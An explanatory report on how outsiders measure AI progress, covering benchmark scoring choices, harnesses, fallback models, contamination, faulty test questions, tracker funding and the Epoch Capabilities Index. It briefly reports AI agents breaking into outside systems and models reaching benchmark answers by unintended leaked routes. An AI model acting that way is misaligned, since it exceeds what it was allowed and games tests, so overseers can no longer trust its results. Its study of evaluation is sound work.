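# Tracking AI progress across labs: benchmarks, release dates, compute estimates and the reliability of companies' own claims

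## What is being tracked, by whom, and from what evidence

Tracking AI progress means estimating how capable the largest AI models are and how quickly they improve, from outside the companies that train them. A *lab* here is a company or institute that trains its own large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Alibaba. A *frontier model* is one that is among the most capable at the time of its release. Each lab knows a good deal about its own models but much less about its rivals'. Everyone else works from test results, launch dates, estimates of the hardware used and whatever the labs choose to publish.

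Trackers want to know which lab leads, how far behind the others are, how fast the best models improve, and whether that rate is changing. The questions get harder in that order. Naming a leader takes only a ranking, but measuring how far behind the next lab is requires a scale on which the gaps between scores are meaningful. Measuring the rate of improvement requires that scale to stay consistent for years. Showing that progress has accelerated requires comparing two rates, each measured with some error, and finding a difference too large for those errors to explain.

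Even a ranking can rest on small differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the March 2026 scores on Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The points work like chess ratings. By the standard chess formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI amounts to about 53 wins in 100 votes, ties aside, so someone who tried both companies' models on a handful of questions would have struggled to tell which ranked higher.

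Governments are one audience for this information. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has agreements with the big American labs, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among their purposes. Safety researchers want warning before models can do something dangerous, such as run AI research without people. Forecasters and investors extrapolate the trends. A New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in April 2026 described Wall Street studying one nonprofit's chart for signs that the AI boom was fading or speeding up. Artificial Analysis' *FAQ* puts buyers first, offering to help them choose "which AI technology is best for their use case".

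These people do not all need the same answer. A firm that wants a model for customer service cares about what it can buy today, and at what price and speed. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know what the strongest existing model can do, whether or not it is on sale, and preferably with its safeguards switched off. The two could therefore correctly name different leaders on the same day.

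### How a model comes to exist

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During *pretraining*, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, software adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage except buildings, power supplies and chip orders. One outside research group, Epoch AI, received $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. But outsiders can tell little from looking at a data centre about which model is training there, or whether the chips are serving customers instead.

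Later training makes the base model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Along the way the lab saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the parameters. Outsiders rarely see those either. In November 2026, however, OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators access to checkpoints, source code and training data as each one's work required, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company was under political pressure after its agents had broken into outside systems. One of the four, METR, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators will assess alignment (whether the models do as they should) and monitoring, so their access will be less helpful for judging which lab is ahead.

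A lab may use a finished model internally for some time before any customer can, and some models never go on sale. An *internal model* is one that a lab has trained and may be using, but has not released. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST noted that some covered state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. It did not name the models, and evaluators' confidentiality terms often keep such results private. People sometimes use an unreleased model without knowing it, because labs can enter one on Arena under an anonymous label.

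Independent measurement becomes routine once a model is released. Most labs offer a model through an app and through an API, a connection that lets other people's software send it requests. Anyone willing to pay can then test it, but the lab can still alter or retire it. Other labs publish the model's parameters, or weights. Anyone can download such an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machines, and its maker cannot quietly change it afterwards. In March 2026 the highest-rated open-weight model on Arena was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, 49 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing the weights does not reveal the training data or most of the training history.

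### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, was published in 2020 and consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law, on which random guessing earns 25%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) traces its history in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3 scored 43.9% at its release, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, where the differences could be noise, and the labs have stopped reporting their scores. MMLU has reached *saturation*, which means the best models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

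A language model on its own only turns input into output. To work through a longer job, it needs a *harness*, the software and tools that pass it tasks during a test and collect its answers. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses a harness called Stirrup for office-style tasks. Stirrup gives a model up to 100 turns, web search, a file system and the ability to run code. The same model may score lower in a harness without web search.

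*Reasoning effort*, a setting for how much computation a model may use to think before it answers, often appears as a tag after the model's name. When Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, came out in early 2025, the best result was 13.4%, which Lee credits to "o3-mini (high)". Without the tag, a reader could not tell whether a rival scored lower because it was a weaker model or because it ran at a lower effort setting.

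*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools or more attempts. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the founders of Artificial Analysis recall that Google got Gemini 1.0 Ultra to beat GPT-4's MMLU score by putting 32 worked examples in the prompt. This is a legitimate way to find out what Gemini could do, but the comparison is misleading if GPT-4's score came from a plainer prompt. With too little elicitation, a hurried evaluator may report a weak result as the model's limit when more effort would have improved it.

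*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model score well by recall. Outsiders can seldom prove it because they do not have the training data. Stanford HAI records that in 2025 critics suspected Meta of training its Llama 4 model on benchmark test material, and that Meta disputed this.

### Who does the tracking, and who pays

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that runs benchmarks, estimates training compute and combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *our funding* page is unusually detailed. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy, has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. These grants make up well over nine-tenths of the donations listed with an amount. Epoch AI also does contract work for organisations it measures. OpenAI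 worked with it on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind and xAI have hired it to evaluate models. Epoch AI invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. It considers editorial independence when choosing partners and commits to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements. Disclosure leaves the conflict of interest in place but lets readers check whether a result concerns a client.

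METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit of about 30 people. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Donations fund nearly all of METR's work, along with a small contract from the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it accepts model access and "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text that labs charge for). Running long tasks on frontier models is expensive, so this help is valuable, and a lab could withdraw it.

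Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from many labs and publishes the scores alongside price and speed. It earns money from subscriptions and private benchmarking, some of it for AI companies. Its founders told Latent Space that nobody pays to appear on the public site. Labs sometimes give the company private access to a model, and the version it tests could differ from the one customers get. To check for this, staff register accounts under other domains and rerun the tests without the lab knowing who is running them. The founders say no lab has objected, since each wants to be sure its competitors cannot cheat either.

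Arena has moved furthest from its origins. It began as a student project at Berkeley and now has venture backing. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) announced a $150 million round in January of that year. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported a total of more than 82 million votes and annualized revenue of $100 million within eight months of launching its paid service. The market for its paid evaluations includes the labs it ranks. The site's rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, restricts the leaderboard to models that the public can use or soon will. It also lets a lab test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results privately before deciding which to launch. Any lab can do this, but one that tries ten variants has more chances of a lucky score than one that tries two. Arena partly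 addresses this by treating a model's early score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, mostly compiles other people's measurements. Its 2026 comparisons between labs, between the US and China, and between open and closed models are all based on Arena scores, so a flaw in Arena's ratings would affect all of them. Epoch AI has also worked with the Index on research and with METR on a software benchmark, and the UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors. Trackers that agree may have started from the same data, so their sources are worth checking.

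In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release with the labs' consent. Its American counterpart is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its official term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

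The US centre has better access to AI models than one would expect from its budget. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, which continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Labs often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model's refusal of a dangerous request is little evidence of whether it could have carried it out. The public sees very little of this work. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in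 September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

### Scores, dates, compute and companies' statements

Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of what a model can do, and outsiders can often reproduce them. But they cover only tasks that someone has managed to write down and grade. Lee points out that in much real work, the goal shifts along the way, other people are involved, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Scores may not show how much a model has improved at such work. A released model's score also doesn't show what the same lab has in house.

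Release dates are public and precise, so a lab's lead can be expressed in months. But a release date marks when a company decided to launch, which can depend on safety testing, a chip shortage or a rival's announcement. If one lab releases a model within weeks of finishing training and another waits half a year, the gap between their release dates may not reflect a gap in their technology.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, indicates how much effort went into it. It also gives some indication of what might come next, since large computing sites take time to build. Labs seldom publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from chips, running time and cost, and these inputs can be unreliable. For example, the reported $4.6 million training cost of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, which the programmer Simon Willison repeated from CNBC, comes from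 one anonymous source. Labs also differ in how much capability they get from their compute. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 Arena points of the top American model, and its strength relative to costlier systems made some investors reconsider how much money labs needed to compete.

Companies' own statements cover unreleased models, training methods and the use of AI inside the lab, which the other evidence cannot. But the companies have products to sell and investors to persuade. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, and it cites cases in which models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported. Outsiders can rerun the tests on a released model, but without an access agreement they have to rely on what the lab says about an internal one, and the lab chooses which results to publish and when.

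## How a benchmark score is produced and how it goes wrong

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. To produce a score, the tester has to decide which version of the model to use, how to word the questions, how long the model may think, how many tries it gets, how to interpret its replies and what to do when it doesn't reply. Tests that involve tools and long tasks require even more decisions. Two honest testers can therefore report different scores for the same model, and leaderboards rarely show their choices.

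### The model and the question

The same open-weight model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, changing nothing else, and reported in its Gradient Updates newsletter that every model's scores differed between hosts. Some hosts cut answers off early or returned nothing, and for this experiment Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after retries as wrong answers. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never reached Amazon's servers, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts did noticeably worse with newly released models, which are the ones people most want scores for.

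The API used to test a model can also affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own API and a generic one that many testers use for convenience.

The next step is wording the prompt. Epoch AI compared how four software libraries run GPQA Diamond. All four use the same questions and answers, but the instructions around them and the temperature vary. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each next piece of text.

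| Library | Instructions to the model | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step; no fixed format for the answer | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then end with a line in a fixed format | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the letter of the chosen option at the end | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with a line in a fixed format | 0.5 |

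The libraries also differ in whether they add a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the question. OpenAI's simple-evals uses a one-line message for some models, a long one for two older Claude models and none for reasoning models.

Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much, though six points would be a respectable lead on a leaderboard. The prompt's wording therefore probably matters little for a modern model on a simple test. Epoch AI also found that the labs' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond matched independent runs.

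### The harness

Agreement on a score is harder to reach when a model has to complete a task instead of answering a multiple-choice question. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a project's code and a bug report, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test.

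Epoch AI caused a jump of this kind in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness, test environment and token limits. Key models performed significantly better when it re-ran them. The default chart on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now leaves out all results from before the upgrade. Combining the old and new results would have made the effect of the upgrade look like AI progress.

A much larger effect appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares how many actions a model takes with how many human players needed. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every lab's models and carries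 forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
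| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The usual summary, 63% against 99.9%, compares the best run in each column. With both at max effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. One choice can also change how much another matters. Turning the effort down from max to low lowered Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness, but by less than one point in the Provider Adapter. More effort does not always help. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

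OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already offered an explanation in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a higher score, but ARC Prize later measured an even larger difference in its own runs on Astra.

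ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares labs under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with those conditions. OpenAI objects that a generic harness misrepresents a model whose training and products both rely on retained reasoning. Both positions are reasonable, but a reader who sets Astra's 99.9% beside a rival's score from the Standard harness is comparing harnesses as well as models.

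### Attempts, grading and averaging

In the simplest method, single-attempt scoring, the model gets one try at each question and its score is the share it gets right. Models answer with some randomness, so a second run of the same test gives a slightly different score. Careful testers therefore repeat the whole test and average the results. According to Epoch AI, 8 to 32 repetitions are usual for GPQA Diamond.

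Other methods use the extra tries to raise the score. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and a selector, such as a second model, picks the one to submit. Another version has no selector and gives credit if any of the n answers is right. Willison noted that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse-engineering software. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 70% of the time on every task would get the same score, because the chance of four failures in a row is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Astra may do much better than 70% on its first try, but readers can't tell from the published figure.

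Majority voting submits whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model gets a question right in 60% of its tries, a vote over 25 tries will be right about 85% of the time. Voting lowers the score on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Readers cannot always tell whether a lab has used it. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, for example, names voting only as one possible reason why OpenAI announced a higher score for o3-mini than Epoch AI measured.

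Labs also choose among effort settings. OpenAI edited the scores in its launch post for Astra after publication, and it describes them there as "the maximum at any effort" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). Taking the maximum biases scores slightly upward. If six settings are equally good and each result has a random error of about one point, the best of the six results will overstate the model's ability by about 1.3 points on average. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points anyway, depending on the checkpoint, harness and run.

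Software must then find the answer in what the model wrote. For GPQA Diamond, it usually searches for a pattern of characters, such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. If the search is too rigid, a model that correctly writes "so it must be C" gets no credit. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against tests. A second language model often grades free-form answers, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect. Published descriptions of grading can also be wrong. In a correction to its *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 system card* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had described a grading change for the BenchCAD benchmark that its published runs had not used.

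The last step is to divide the number of problems solved by the number tested, and testers do not always test the same number. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out the other 16 could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller because models had solved 11 of the 16 in other runs.

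### How large a lead has to be

Even a perfectly run test samples only a few of the questions its makers could have asked. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically change with a different set of questions of the same kind:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 85% on GPQA Diamond, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of the time, the underlying ability lies within two standard errors of the score, so this model's could be between 80% and 90%.

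If a rival scores 88%, its score has a similar standard error. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is larger, at about 3.4 points. The rival's three-point lead is smaller than that, so it is weak evidence that the rival is better. For a three-point lead to equal two standard errors, the benchmark would need around 1,000 questions.

This calculation slightly understates the evidence for the leader, because both models answered the same questions. If both fail the hardest ones, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. A three-point lead on GPQA Diamond is six questions. If the leader alone was right on 13 questions and the other model alone on 7, the lead still isn't convincing, because 20 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the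 time.

Some testers print a margin beside each score. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond in June 2026, with a margin of 1.94 points. The formula gives 1.8. Repeating the test would reduce the part of the error that comes from the model's randomness, but not the part that comes from having only 198 questions. A margin of this kind covers only chance, so one printed beside either of Astra's scores would not have reflected the 37-point gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses.

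### When a weaker model answers some of the questions

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with safeguards that made it unusually hard to test. Software screened each prompt for dangerous topics in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts. Testers who used the API got a refusal instead, unless they switched on a fallback that sent the prompt to Opus 4.8. Each tester had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score.

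Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before release with Anthropic's support, included answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, in Fable 5's scores. Opus 4.8 was used for about 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and the combined score of 64.9 put Fable 5 in first place. On Humanity's Last Exam, the fallback rate was 9% and the combined score was 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8 on its own. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as on the rest, it supplied roughly 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would have led without them.

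The choice mattered far more on GPQA Diamond. Vals AI also used the fallback for its main scores, and its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a high rate of refusals as the reason. Vals AI also calculated the score with refusals counted as failures. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the score then fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The difference is about 75 questions that Fable 5 would not answer and Opus 4.8 got right. The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the index's tasks involve the flagged subjects.

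Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports separate results for the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the comparable measure. The pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%.

None of these methods shows how Fable 5 would score on the full benchmark without its safeguards, which is what a tester would most like to know. Counting refusals as failures makes a model look incapable when it may only be restricted, while the blended score credits Fable 5 with another model's answers. Scoring only the tasks Fable 5 answered itself leaves out most of the biology and cybersecurity tasks, so the result no longer represents the original benchmark. Mythos 5, the version without the public safeguards, was not on general release, and outsiders could not test it independently. Anthropic's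 own figures, compared by R&D World (2026), suggest that the safeguards have little effect on performance in ordinary software work. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and Fable 5 scored 80.0%. The gap was 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another agentic coding test.

The problem was still there in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%, so more than half of the successes credited to Fable 5.1 involved another model.

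### Saturation

Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score, as happened with MMLU. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated at 94%, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A model at that level misses about 12 of the 198 questions, and some of those may have wrong or debatable official answers.

The hardest tests tend to be small, which makes the last few points even less informative. On Tier 4, the most difficult part of its FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI scores models on the 41 problems it has kept private, so each is worth 2.4 points. Astra's 97.6% means it missed one problem. Fable 5 missed five in June, for a score of 88% with a standard error of about five points.

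Benchmarks now saturate quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 leading at 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement declared ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 and a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitBench saturated. ARC-AGI-3 could not rank models in March because they all scored near zero, and by September Astra's score in the stronger harness was too close to the maximum to show the limit of its ability. Scores in the Standard harness can still rise, which is a practical reason to keep reporting them.

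A saturated benchmark can still show that a new model is worse than its predecessors. But it gives only a lower limit on what the best models can do, and its scores will level off whether or not progress has slowed.

### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified was clearly at risk of contamination because its problems come from 12 public code projects, and labs commonly train on public code. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 by having experts remove bad problems from an older benchmark, then abandoned the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sets out the evidence.

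The company became suspicious when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting with a particular name, although the problem description did not. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that setting from a later version of the Django software.

OpenAI then searched for contamination systematically. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each problem and had it prompt three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 15 turns with varied approaches. Another model rated how much each had reproduced from memory. To rule out false alarms, OpenAI checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer, and staff read the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's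 identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

This method can show that a model has seen a problem, but not how much that raised its score. A model may also have seen a problem even if it fails to recite the answer. OpenAI found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but it did not produce a corrected score for any model. Doing so would probably require training the same model again on cleaner data.

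Prevention is easier in principle. Benchmark makers can put their files behind a password. They can also add a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that labs can use to find the files and remove them from training data, though this helps only if labs filter for it.

Models with web access can also find answers during the test. Epoch AI blocks the internet when it runs SWE-bench Verified and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. BrowseComp tests web research and needs the web, so Anthropic looks for leaks afterwards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, better detection found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version of the test, it found 11 such answers, blocked the leaks and reran those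 questions. The model still got eight right, so marking all 11 wrong would have understated its ability.

### Faulty questions

OpenAI's second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that some of its problems were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't specify, such as the name of a function. Others checked for features that the description never mentioned. The faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

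OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other labs to do the same, but in June 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 95.0% for Fable 5. Vals AI measured the same figure. Fable 5 therefore failed only 25 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of those that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It may be unusually good at guessing what a project's maintainers would have wanted, or it may have seen their solutions, and the score is consistent with both explanations. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark but labels it "Flawed".

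OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark also, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 27.4% of the tasks were broken according to an AI-assisted review, and 34.1% according to human engineers. Some tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while others check too little and raise scores by passing incomplete work, so the net effect on any one model is hard to guess.

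OpenAI had an interest in the outcome of its audit, since the 80.3% belonged to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its own GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%. But it used five engineers per flagged task, which makes its estimate more credible than its commercial position would suggest. A second audit also found problems with the benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed. Datacurve has an interest too, because it makes DeepSWE, a competing benchmark.

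Epoch AI had less to gain from the errors it found, since they were in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians had reviewed the problems, but after a second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correction. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

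Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page puts the final share of problems with errors higher again, at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and some take days, so it is not very surprising that human reviewers missed mistakes in the answers. This kind of checking has become practical because AI models can work through hundreds of such problems.

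Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that the models rank much as they did before but all scored higher after the correction. The old leaderboard was a fair guide to which model was better at mathematics, but it understated how good they all were. Comparing a score from before June 12, 2026 with a later one mixes the models' improvement with the effect of correcting the answers.

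### What private test sets can fix

The usual defence against contamination is to keep the questions secret, so that models can't pick up the answers from the open web. Epoch AI has published 12 of the FrontierMath problems as samples and reports scores on the rest. ARC Prize also withholds the games used for its official results.

Benchmark questions can never be completely secret, because the model has to receive them. Testing a closed model means sending them to the lab's computers. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. According to The Batch, ARC Prize refused to expose its private games on those terms and ran no verified test of the model. Secrecy also worsens the hosting problem described earlier. A lab's own service is the natural reference for how its open-weight model should perform, but testers may prefer to send private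 questions to another host whose data security they trust more.

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI holds back. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders comparing the labs' scores have to take into account that OpenAI can see most of the answers and other labs cannot.

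Keeping a test set private doesn't prevent faulty questions and may hide them for longer. Anyone can read a problem in SWE-bench Verified and object to it, but only a few people could read most of FrontierMath, and its errors lasted until Epoch AI rechecked the problems.

Another approach is to ask questions that nobody has answered, so that no solution can be in the training data. Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, gives models unsolved mathematical problems, with one attempt at each and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. This protection ends when someone publishes a solution, because later models may train on it. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that solved many of the problems in the set.

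## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

No single test can track progress for long. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition for strong American school students. GSM8K therefore had little room left to measure improvement after GPT-4. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 91% on OTIS Mock AIME at high effort and 27% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark on which the models of 2023 would almost certainly have scored near zero. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years.

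The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 benchmarks into one long scale, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the research and two of its staff co-wrote the paper, but according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, Epoch AI holds all the rights to it and runs it independently.

### The formula

The ECI rests on a formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

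score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, or ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The approach comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

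On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 should score σ(0), or 50%. A model at 160 should score σ(1), or 73%, and one at 170 should score σ(2), or 88%. The first ten extra ECI points add 23 percentage points to the score, the next ten add 15, and another ten would add only 7. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would think progress was slowing, even though ECI rose by ten points each time.

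Slopes differ considerably between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks, while ARC-AGI, a predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, uses visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
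| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

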